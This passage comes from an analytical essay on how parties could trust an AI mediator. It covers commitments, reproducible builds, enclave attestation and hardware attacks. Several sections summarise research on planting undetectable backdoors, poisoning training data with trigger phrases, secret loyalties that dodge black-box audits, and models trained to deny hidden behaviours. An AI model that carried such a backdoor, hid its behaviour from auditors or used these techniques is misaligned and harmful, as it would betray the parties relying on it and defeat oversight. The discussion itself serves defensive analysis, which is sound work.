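
The auctioneer can cheat in another way if it passes the commitments between bidders. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) describes an auctioneer that hides bidder A from bidder B, gets A to reveal its bid first, and then shows B a new commitment to a fake bid based on A's. Neither bidder can detect this alone. The paper proposes that everyone post commitments on a channel that all can see and nobody can censor, such as a public blockchain. In a two-party sale, a direct line between the parties' lawyers would be enough.

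### One rule for everyone, even a secret one

An operator that follows its rules in one negotiation could still use different rules for the next customer. Kroll and colleagues define procedural regularity as an assurance to each person that the same procedure applied to them as to others, and that nobody designed it to disadvantage them in particular. It helps if the operator fixes and reliably records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect. An operator that wrote its prompt after learning that Birch was the buyer could add a neutral-sounding sentence that put Birch at a disadvantage.

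The rule need not be public. A talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, outlines a protocol that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to produce audit logs that anyone can check. In mediation, the operator would commit to its rule once, then for each sale commit to the submissions and publish a proof that applying the rule to them produced the proposal. After a hundred sales, a customer could check that all hundred used the same rule, without seeing anyone else's figures. The rule could still be a bad one, since a mediator that favoured every seller by $1.5 million would pass this check.

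Canetti and colleagues, whose paper was earlier called "Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms", add a way to prove that a secret rule has some desirable property. The designer commits to the rule and proves, for instance, that each participant does best by reporting their values honestly. After the participants report, the designer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rule. All of this depends on certain calculations being too hard for an attacker, as web browser encryption does.

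In an example from Canetti and colleagues, a seller offers two half chances of getting an item, each at its own secret price. The buyer gets the first half chance if half its reported value is at least the first price, and also gets the second if that same amount is at least the second price. With prices of 50 and 30, a buyer that values the item at 90 gets nothing by being honest, since 45 is below 50. If it claims 100, it gets the item for 80 and gains 10. Canetti and colleagues show that honesty is always best exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that the hidden prices meet this condition before the buyer reports anything.

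Keeping a mediator's rules secret helps protect it, because a buyer without the prompt and weights cannot practise injection attacks on a private copy. But the proofs assure the parties only of an exact mathematical statement. They can show that the first price is no higher than the second, but not that the prompt treats both sides fairly. It seems reasonable to keep a pricing formula secret under this scheme, but the parties should insist on reading the prompt.

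### False statements and refusals to open

A commitment binds a party to what it said, whether or not that was true. A seller can commit to a false minimum price of $90 million, and the commitment will still verify when opened. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work in the blockchain industry, see the same problem in systems where AI agents coordinate through a mediator, since users may strategically misreport information to the mediator or their own agents. The parties still need audited accounts or a bank's certificate to deal with false figures, and a commitment can then stop anyone from swapping those documents later.

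A party may also refuse to open its commitment. If only the buyer can open its commitment, it can commit to $95 million, learn the seller's minimum from a leak, claim to have lost its random number, and ask to start again with $81 million. Sending each opening to the mediator at the start prevents this, but gives a dishonest operator something to leak. The parties could instead keep their openings and pay deposits, which they forfeit if they refuse to open. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) notes that nobody can recover the contents of a commitment its maker won't open, so in practice the fine has to come out of money paid when the party commits.

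In this sale, the buyer would gain $7 million by restarting, so a deposit slightly above that should deter it. But an honest bidder could also lose its deposit if a slow connection kept it from opening its commitment in time. If the other side receives the forfeited money, it has a reason to cause such a failure.

Deposits work badly when a rare outcome is worth an enormous amount. Ferreira and Weinberg consider a buyer whose value exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*, for any *x* above 1. Every fixed price earns 1 on average, since *x* × 1/*x* = 1. A dishonest auctioneer commits to *n* fake bids at widely spaced, very high prices, and after seeing the real bid opens only those below it. If the real bid is below them all, the auctioneer opens them all, sells nothing and pays no fine. The auctioneer earns nearly *n* on average and pays at most 1/*n* in expected fines, however large the fine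 for each bid. When very high values are rarer, as they are under an exponential distribution, a moderate fine is enough. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) covers every distribution by raising the price in stages and adjusting the deposits along the way, but this takes more rounds. Deposits of either kind help little when a government has committed to a treaty declaration and would rather forfeit any sum than open it.

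Another remedy is to share the opening key among trustees. Suppose the seller wants to share the number 80 among three trustees so that any two can recover it. The seller picks a random slope, say 37, and draws the line 80 + 37*x*, keeping only remainders after division by 101. The trustees get its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 16, 53 and 90. Any two trustees can work out the line and its height at *x* = 0, which is 80. One trustee alone learns nothing, because every possible secret has a line that connects it to that trustee's point. The seller shares its random number in the same way. The trustees must check at the start that their shares fit the commitment, since a seller who planned to refuse would otherwise hand out meaningless numbers.

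Timed encryption would remove the need for trustees, because anyone can decrypt the message after a long enough computation. Chitra and colleagues say it has seen little practical use, needs stronger assumptions and would slow an auction.

Using trustees makes secrecy depend partly on people again, as it did for Goethe. If any three of five trustees can open a commitment, three dishonest ones can open it early, and three can also block it by refusing to open it. A deposit is simpler and probably sufficient for a company sale, but two rival governments would do better with trustees. If each government appointed two trustees and they agreed on the fifth, neither side's appointees could open a declaration or block its opening alone.

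## Transparent code and why published code is not enough

Forethought suggested that a high-stakes mediator should perhaps have transparent code. Code is transparent if the parties can read it and can also show that it is the code handling their secrets. Publishing the code only lets them read it. There are several steps between publishing code and running it on a remote computer, and a dishonest operator can substitute something else at any of them.

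### From source code to a running program

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor executes. People can read a binary only with great effort, so the parties need readable source code, a way to confirm that a binary was compiled from it, a public record of every binary the operator has released, and evidence that one of those binaries is running.

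Without the source code, the buyer has only the operator's word that the mediator applies the midpoint rule. Even with the code, the buyer's engineers have to read it closely, because a line that rounds every price up to the next $100,000 looks like a way to keep prices tidy but would earn sellers about $50,000 per sale.

If the parties can't check that the binary was compiled from the published source, the operator can publish harmless code and compile something else. In 2020, intruders exploited the same gap at the software company SolarWinds without changing its stored source code. Their program ran on the machine that compiled the company's product and swapped in an altered file each time compilation began. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it to thousands of customers. The valid signatures showed only who had released the program.

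A reproducible build makes this kind of swap detectable, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same binary. Ordinary builds vary because compilers insert the time or folder names, or process files in no fixed order. Developers have to remove these differences and specify the exact version of every tool. The buyer's and seller's engineers can then each compile the mediator on their own machines and compare its hash with the operator's.

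The compiler may still be corrupt. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the classic attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, the resulting program would also accept a secret password of his. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes into the new binary whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the corrupt binary would get another corrupt binary.

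A similar compiler could recognise the mediator's price rule and alter it. If both parties' engineers used that compiler, all the hashes would match even though every copy contained the trap. David A. Wheeler later developed a check called diverse double-compiling. The engineers compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting binary to compile the same source. If the suspect compiler contains no trap and its builds are reproducible, the final binary should be identical to the suspect one. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to plant a compatible trap in the unrelated compiler too.

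An operator with honest source code and a reproducible build could still install a special version for one sale, sign it with its usual key, and delete it afterwards. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. The operator adds the hash of every release to a public list that can only grow, and the parties' software refuses to send secrets to any binary not on the list. Outsiders can then ask for the source code of every entry.

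To make the log easy to check, its keeper hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single top hash covers the whole log. With about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given binary is in the log. Other short proofs show that today's log only adds to yesterday's. But the keeper could show the buyer one log and everyone else another, so the parties should compare their top hash with the one outsiders see.

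Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, applies this to AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple logs every production release, and the phone sends its data only to a server whose hardware certifies that it is running a logged release. Apple promised to publish the binaries within 90 days of logging them, but it publishes source code for only some components, so outsiders have to reverse-engineer most of the system because they can't rebuild it from source. A 90-day delay would also be too long for the buyer of a company, who may have signed by then. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, and rivals would be unlikely to let one of themselves control all three.

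Without evidence from the hardware, an operator could complete all the earlier steps honestly and then run a different program on another machine.

### Weights that anyone can download and nobody can read

This chain is useful for ordinary software because someone can read the source code it starts from. A model's judgement is in its weights, which are unreadable, so a matching hash shows only that everyone has the same file. Shumailov and colleagues note that checking an AI system fully inside a secure enclave is impractical or impossible unless its weights and supporting software are open. Even if they are open, the parties would know exactly which model was running but not how it would judge a warranty.

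The closest equivalent to a model's source code is its training data, its training program and the random numbers used in training, so the closest equivalent to a reproducible build is training the model again. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and small differences in how machines do arithmetic can change the result. Developers who publish weights also often keep the training data private.

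### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The paper proves two theorems about whether the bank could find out.

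The first assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure, and someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs can't feasibly detect it. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Only the holder of the private key can produce valid signatures, so the bank could run tests for years without triggering the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help it make new ones. But someone who examined the network itself might notice the part that checks signatures.

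The second theorem covers someone who has the weights and the training data as well. It applies to a particular method, Random Fourier Features, which produces a network of the form

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ).

Here *x* is a list of *d* numbers describing the application, and ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of *x* and a random list *g*ᵢ. Training sets only the *w*ᵢ. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Some newer encryption standards rely on similar assumptions. If the lattice problems are hard in this sense, then for any distribution of data and any *ε* > 0, the trainer can plant a backdoor such that no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. Triggering the backdoor requires changing about *d*^*ε* of the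 *d* numbers, by a total distance of about *d*^*ε*.

The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the *g*ᵢ. The *g*ᵢ look random, but the trainer chooses them so that, for a secret list *k*, each ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, this changes the sign of every term and reverses the decision.

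If the company supplies only computing power, the bank can choose the random numbers itself or generate them jointly with the company, as the parties did for the mediator's seed. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the problem is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as an AI developer does.

The second construction has serious limits. It covers only networks with one hidden layer that give yes-or-no answers. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can get *k* by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the lattice-based version even better than the backdoor does.

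Their own backdoor works in deep networks and lets the trainer change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, so a model could produce nearly the same output for a harmful contract as for a harmless one. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m* using fixed random weights, the honest and backdoored networks differ statistically by only about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Without the key, finding such pairs of inputs is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof also requires that inputs be whole numbers from a limited range and that the later layers not magnify or shrink differences too much.

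Ordinary language models don't have this structure, so neither white-box result shows that a mediator's model could hide a backdoor from everyone who has its weights. But both results rule out an efficient test that detects backdoors in every kind of network. A developer's claim that experts inspected the weights and found nothing is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

### What poisoners and auditors have managed

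An outsider can plant a simple backdoor with little material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 such documents, but not when there were 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Writing gibberish is a much cruder behavior than shifting a price by 1 percent. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made the model switch languages.

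Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. The text later entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could exploit it to bypass the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish this kind of backdoor from a secret loyalty, in which a model serves someone's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the abilities that a full secret loyalty would require, but a mediator that favoured one company in one kind of dispute would still be a serious problem.

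In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open model to favour one politician under narrow conditions. The models did so in about 70 percent of the conversations that met those conditions and at most 2.5 percent of similar ones that didn't. Auditors then tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty through prompts. Without the politician's name, they succeeded 0 percent of the time, even when they knew the conditions. With the name, no technique succeeded more than 17 percent of the time on any of the three models.

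In a company sale, each party mainly suspects the other, so they would at least know which name to test. Swapping the firms' roles in test sales would expose a loyalty triggered by the name alone, but could miss one that also required, for example, a dispute over patents. An AI monitor that read samples of Lamerton and Roger's training data did better than the questioning, although its precision fell as the poisoned examples became rarer. Auditors should therefore ask for the training data as well as the weights.

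Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test so far in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and passed if any guess was right. It passed in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which had another model write varied opening texts for the tested model to continue. On the models hardest to audit, the average pass rate across tools was 22.2 percent.

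Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. Tools that examine a model's internal activity improved results on some models and worsened them on others, and none beat the best prompt-based method. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely.

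Suppose a developer's model shifts the price by 1 percent in each of a hundred sales like the $87.5 million one, and the developer collects the total difference, which is also $87.5 million. If an audit catches 58 percent of such schemes and a caught developer gains nothing, the scheme is profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds about $63 million. At a detection rate of 22.2 percent, the penalty would have to exceed about $307 million.

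Auditors do better against backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with such backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which were close to a trigger containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", but none of them set off the backdoor.

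*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also proves an encouraging theorem about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The labels mark which inputs should trigger the backdoor, and the model has to learn the secret rule from the labelled examples. A defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In tests on four models, attackers installed a simple secret rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

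Parties checking a mediator before a negotiation wouldn't have those labelled examples, because nobody would yet have seen the backdoor operate. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who alter the weights or the random numbers used in training. It therefore gives some assurance against an outsider who plants documents on the web, but very little against a dishonest developer.

### What the parties can do with the weights

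Publishing the weights also lets a party test manipulative submissions offline. A buyer with the weights can calculate which change to each word would lower the price most, make the best change, and repeat, which works better than writing 500 variants and testing each one. In 2023, researchers found that texts optimised this way on open models sometimes also worked on closed ones, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence.

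The danger of open weights depends on what the model controls. If each party has its own copy, which can only fill in that party's form, open weights do little harm. The exception is that the seller could put text in its accounts to mislead the buyer's copy. If one central model reads both sides' papers and sets the price, practising with the open weights could be worth the full $7 million to the buyer.

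Each side could appoint auditors to examine a central model's weights on an isolated machine, while the parties themselves see only the hash. Shumailov and colleagues suggest having a public model examine a private one inside a trusted environment. Alternatively, the operator could publish the hash, wait for the parties to submit their papers, and only then release the weights so that everyone can re-run the mediation. This would prevent the parties from practising on the exact model beforehand and the operator from switching it afterwards. But the parties would disclose their papers to a model that only the auditors had tested, and later customers could practise on the released weights.

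I think the parties should publish the weights when they can use separate copies, and otherwise rely on auditors from both sides.

### Programs that read each other

Readable code could also let delegates trust each other without a mediator. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to delay a risky product. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both delay and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by releasing, so both release and get 1.

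In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. One such program is: "If the other program is identical to this one, delay. Otherwise, release." If both companies submit it, both delay and get 3. A company that submits anything else faces a rival that releases and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to deviate, even though they play only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

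That program is fragile, because a single extra comma in one copy makes both companies release. Later researchers designed programs that search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, or that simulate it. Both approaches are hard to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how to prove from its weights that it will keep a promise, and a simulation may omit the circumstance that triggers a betrayal. Two companies could check that their delegates had the same hash, but different private instructions could still make the delegates behave differently.

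Companies may also refuse to let others inspect their agents. Sun and colleagues note that agents may keep their parameters private for commercial reasons, and that a mediator that can simulate them repeatedly can find the move that exploits them best. DiGiovanni and Clifton write in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that earlier work on mutually transparent programs neglected private information, which is the main difficulty in the company sale. They propose a framework in which agents can also disclose private information conditionally.

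*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, ICML 2026) proves a result about agents whose code nobody can read, in games like the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is best for everyone but risky. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. To see the risk, suppose two hunters each get 4 if both hunt a stag. A hunter who chases a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who doubts that the other will hunt the stag will therefore chase the hare.

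In Ondras's design, every agent goes through a wrapper, a small program that takes a binding statement of "cooperate" or "defect" from each. One such wrapper makes both agents hunt the stag if both said "cooperate" and otherwise sends both after hares. An agent then gets 4 or 2 by saying "cooperate" and always 2 by saying "defect", so "cooperate" is never worse and sometimes better. Ondras proves this for every two-player game with the Stag Hunt's ordering of payoffs, and for a class of games with more players. Both saying "defect" can still be an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone.

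The proof assumes a trusted source that truthfully confirms the agents' statements. A companion paper, *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, describes the development's single trust assumption as an outside attestation that "faithfully reflects intent". The auditors couldn't establish this for a language model with a possible backdoor, and Ondras only sketches how secure hardware might provide such an attestation. The result is therefore most useful when the wrapper controls the action, for instance by holding both companies' deposits, because the agents' intentions then matter much less.

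### A small shell that the parties can prove correct

A mediator can use the same approach by putting a small, readable program around the model and giving that program control of everything the parties want guaranteed. *Right to History* (2026) describes such a system for AI agents. Its small trusted core includes the event log and the component that enforces limits on what agents may do, and the language models are treated as untrusted.

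Suppose the shell of the company-sale mediator receives the sealed limits *s* and *b*, with *b* at least as large as *s*, and the model suggests an adjustment *a*, in millions of dollars, after reading the papers. The parties have agreed to cap the adjustment at $1 million, so a programmer might write

*p* = ½(*s* + *b*) + max(−1, min(1, *a*)).

This works at $80 million and $95 million. But if the limits are $80 million and $80.5 million and the model suggests adding 1, the price is $81.25 million, which the buyer would reject. Tests using typical sales might never reveal the mistake. Someone trying to prove that every price is acceptable to both sides would find that the proof fails, and would correct the rule to

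*p* = min(*b*, max(*s*, ½(*s* + *b*) + max(−1, min(1, *a*)))).

One can then prove that, for every value of *a*, the price lies between *s* and *b* and within $1 million of the midpoint. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so it holds even if the model has an undetectable backdoor or an injected document has taken it over.

The parties could prove other properties of the shell in the same way, for example that it rejects any submission that doesn't match the earlier commitment and that it stops answering after the agreed number of questions. The most valuable proof would show that the buyer receives nothing that depends on the seller's minimum except the agreed output. This proof is strongest when each party has its own copy of the model, because a central model's adjustment could still reveal information through the price.

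Verification of this kind is feasible for small programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof for seL4, an operating system core of roughly 9,000 lines of code. The proof took many person-years. A mediator's shell could be smaller, but it would run on an operating system and need encryption software, and errors in either could undermine the shell. *Right to History* leaves the machine-checked proof of its own core to future work.

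The proofs also apply to a mathematical description, which may not match the running system. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) says its users must still trust Lean's proof checker, the definitions written in Lean, and the stated assumptions about the outside world. *PerMIT* (2026), which verifies part of a memory system for AI agents, likewise warns that its proofs don't show that the deployed software matches the model. Writing the proofs did lead to corrections in PerMIT's specification, which is a good reason to attempt them.

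The shell cannot read a contract or decide what a warranty is worth. The model makes those judgements, and no theorem about the shell shows that they are fair. In a company sale, the parties can limit their reliance on the model because they are bargaining mostly over a price, which the shell can bound. In a treaty that depends on whether a radar station counts as defensive, there may be no number to bound, and the parties would be relying almost entirely on the model.

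## Secure hardware that proves what it is running

Published code and a public log don't show which program the operator is really running. The parties need evidence from the machine itself, which a secure enclave can supply. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing", as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes.

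According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the machine's operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and debugging tools don't work inside the enclave. A remote attestation is the chip's signed statement about the code it is running.

Some enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, isolate a single program. Others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Existing software runs in a virtual machine with little change, but the parties must then trust much more code.

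### A mediation inside an enclave

Suppose the seller and buyer have both compiled the mediator and agree on the hash of the approved build. The sale then proceeds as follows:

1. The operator starts the mediator in an enclave. As the program loads, the processor hashes it. This hash is the program's measurement.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
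3. The seller's computer sends a random number. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, the new public key, the random number and the version of its own firmware (the chip's built-in software). It signs the report with a private key that should exist only in that chip.
4. The seller's computer checks the signature, along with a certificate in which the chip maker vouches for the chip's key. It then compares the measurement with the hash of the approved build.
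5. If everything matches, the seller's computer encrypts "$80 million" with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the program in the enclave can decrypt it.

The buyer's computer makes the same checks before it sends $95 million, so neither side relies on the other's diligence.

Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, build such checks into the handshake with which two computers open an encrypted connection. Each participant writes an attestation policy, a list of the values it will accept, and its software refuses to connect to anything else. A policy for the mediator would cover at least these items:

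| The party checks | This stops the operator from |
|---|---|
| Measurement | running a different program |
| Public key | substituting its own key for the enclave's |
| Random number | reusing an old report |
| Firmware version | using firmware with known flaws |
| Debugging setting | watching the program run |

If the report left out the public key, the operator could forward a genuine report from an honest enclave and attach its own key. The seller would find the report valid and then send its minimum straight to the operator.

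The measurement may also cover less than the parties think. Guo and colleagues explain that the hardware normally measures only the first program to start in a virtual machine, which then loads the operating system and everything else. An operator could therefore get the approved measurement and then load a different mediator. Confidential containers prevent this with a policy that lists the hash of every piece of software the enclave may run. The hardware includes that policy in the signed report.

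Reports can include commitments too. Guo and colleagues put a hash of each participant's data in its report, so that nobody can switch data halfway through a job. A mediator could do the same with the parties' commitments, so the buyer could confirm that the enclave would accept only the minimum the seller had committed to.

### What the signature establishes

A valid report shows that a genuine chip with the stated firmware loaded a program with that measurement. Like a matching hash, it is no evidence that the program is fair. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, points out that a model with poisoned weights will pass attestation and then produce manipulated outputs. Attestation also does not stop prompt injection, because the injected text arrives as ordinary input to the approved program.

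The operator can still refuse to run the enclave, slow it down or shut it off at an awkward moment. It may also be able to return the enclave to an earlier state, because some enclaves will accept an older copy of their own saved data. Suppose the mediator allows three questions about the seller's minimum and saves its count to disk. The operator can't read or alter the encrypted file, but it can restore the copy from before the first question, and the buyer gets three more. The simplest defence is for the seller's own computer to keep the count and approve each question.

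### Adding a graphics processor

Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the parties' secrets must travel between the two. Forough and colleagues cite a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one customer reconstruct another's conversation from data left in shared GPU memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring a GPU into the enclave. The first uses a GPU with its own isolation, encryption and attestation. The main processor can pass the secrets to this GPU without decrypting them, or an enclave on the main processor can decrypt them and re-encrypt them for the GPU. The second uses a GPU with none of these features, which the system attaches to the main processor's enclave as an extension.

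According to Guo and colleagues, Nvidia's Hopper GPUs set aside a region of memory behind a built-in hardware firewall. An enclave on the main processor checks the GPU's attestation and sets up encryption keys with it. The hardware then encrypts everything that passes between them. The parties need to check two attestation reports and confirm that both come from the same system.

This protection reduces throughput by 4 to 8 percent, according to benchmarks cited by Forough and colleagues, and by less when the GPU handles many requests at once. Purely cryptographic methods slow the work down by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Some designers reduce the slowdown further by putting only part of a model in the enclave, but this can expose the model. Forough and colleagues report a 2026 attack on one such design that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. A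 mediator that handles one large sale at a time doesn't need the extra speed, so it has no reason to take that risk.

An enclave can also hide the model's weights from the operator and the parties, so that only the two sides' auditors have seen them. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that users who cannot audit what the program does with their data must trust the model's owner.

Separate enclaves would suit a mediator that gives each party its own copy of the model. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI agent, its model and outside applications in different enclaves on one device. Each component's owner verifies its enclave before sending it any secrets. This slowed the system by less than 5.15 percent on a prototype, used because no chip with the necessary Arm technology was on sale. Owners no longer have to trust about 300,000 lines of code, but they must still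 trust a monitor of about 27,000 lines, three times the size of the seL4 core, which took many years to verify.

### Enclaves in everyday products

In November 2025, Google launched Private AI Compute, a close counterpart to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, to handle AI requests from its Pixel phones. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found a timing side channel that could, in some conditions, reveal which user had sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the service at once. NCC Group also concluded that Google had limited the risk to users' data unless the company as a whole decided to expose it. This helps protect users against a rogue employee, but it would not satisfy a rival of Google's.

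Businesses use enclaves too. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 18 percent of organisations already ran confidential computing in production. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its own staff cannot reach customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders have difficulty verifying such claims, but that a third party verified Amazon's.

### Side channels

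An operator who can't read an enclave's memory may still see which parts of it the processor uses, and when. Suppose a careless programmer has the mediator find the gap between the limits by counting up from the seller's minimum to the buyer's maximum, a million dollars at a time. The operator sees the processor use the same piece of memory 15 times and learns that the limits are $15 million apart. If the buyer is paying the operator, the buyer can subtract that gap from its own maximum of $95 million and learn that the seller's minimum is $80 million.

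Researchers have built tools for this kind of observation. AMD's *TDXRay* describes one, also called TDXRay, that traces the memory use of Intel TDX machines in fine detail. AMD considers such techniques already known and outside the protections it promises for its own enclaves. It takes the same position in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* on attacks that exploit the features for dividing a processor's cache and memory bandwidth.

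AMD advises programmers to write "constant-time" code, which goes through the same steps whatever the secrets are. That is practical for a small program that calculates a midpoint, but harder for a language model, which looks up each fragment of text in a table and takes longer when it has more to read or write. The operator of the seller's copy might learn roughly how long the seller's documents are and how much the model wrote about them. The mediator can hide some of this by padding every document to the same length and releasing every answer at a fixed time.

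### Firmware flaws

Chip makers regularly find and correct mistakes in their firmware. Attestation can show whether a correction is installed, because the signed report includes the firmware version. For example, a flaw in AMD processors let a machine's administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that govern how the processor behaves. AMD issued a fix, and a program in an enclave can confirm from the report that it is in place.

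But the operator can also reinstall old firmware. AMD's safeguard is to give each version a different signing key, which the chip derives from a secret root seed. In simplified form, the seed is *K*₂₅₅, the secret for the highest possible version, and the chip computes the others by repeated hashing:

*K*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*K*ᵥ).

Version 4 firmware receives *K*₄. It can compute *K*₃, but not *K*₅, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. An operator who goes back to a flawed version 4 can therefore steal only keys that careful parties already refuse.

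*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that defeated this safeguard on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. The researchers took control of the chip's security processor through a flaw in old firmware that AMD had disclosed in 2021. This let them recover the root seed, which the chip stores in 256 fuses. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, so an attacker can set one fuse to 1, restart the machine and see whether the derived key has changed. If it has, the fuse was 0; if not, it was already 1. After repeating this for all 256 fuses, the attacker has the whole seed and can sign reports for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the machine's software, but it can be done without opening the case.

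AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a "legacy attack" that does not work on firmware with the 2021 fix. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply about the second step, stealing the seed. AMD's expert saw no need for action because the theft depends on the earlier flaw. This does not protect parties who distrust the operator, because the operator chooses the firmware and can reinstall the old version, steal the seed, and forge reports that the chip is running the newest version. The parties' best response is to refuse reports from that generation of chips.

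A second attack published in 2026, Fabricked, also works without physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud host can interfere with how an AMD processor routes memory traffic as it starts up. The host can then read and change supposedly protected memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers report that the attack succeeds every time. According to Shen and Qin, AMD has responded to software attacks on its firmware and microcode with updates that have higher version numbers, so parties who require a recent version get some protection.

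### Tapping the memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to the server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit that sits between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but on these servers the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text.

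Suppose the mediator always stores the seller's minimum at the same memory address. An attacker who can first make the mediator store each whole number from 1 to 128 there can record the 128 encrypted values. When the mediator stores the real minimum, the attacker matches its encrypted value against the list to learn the number. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that the earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel weakened the encryption to cover up to a terabyte on servers.

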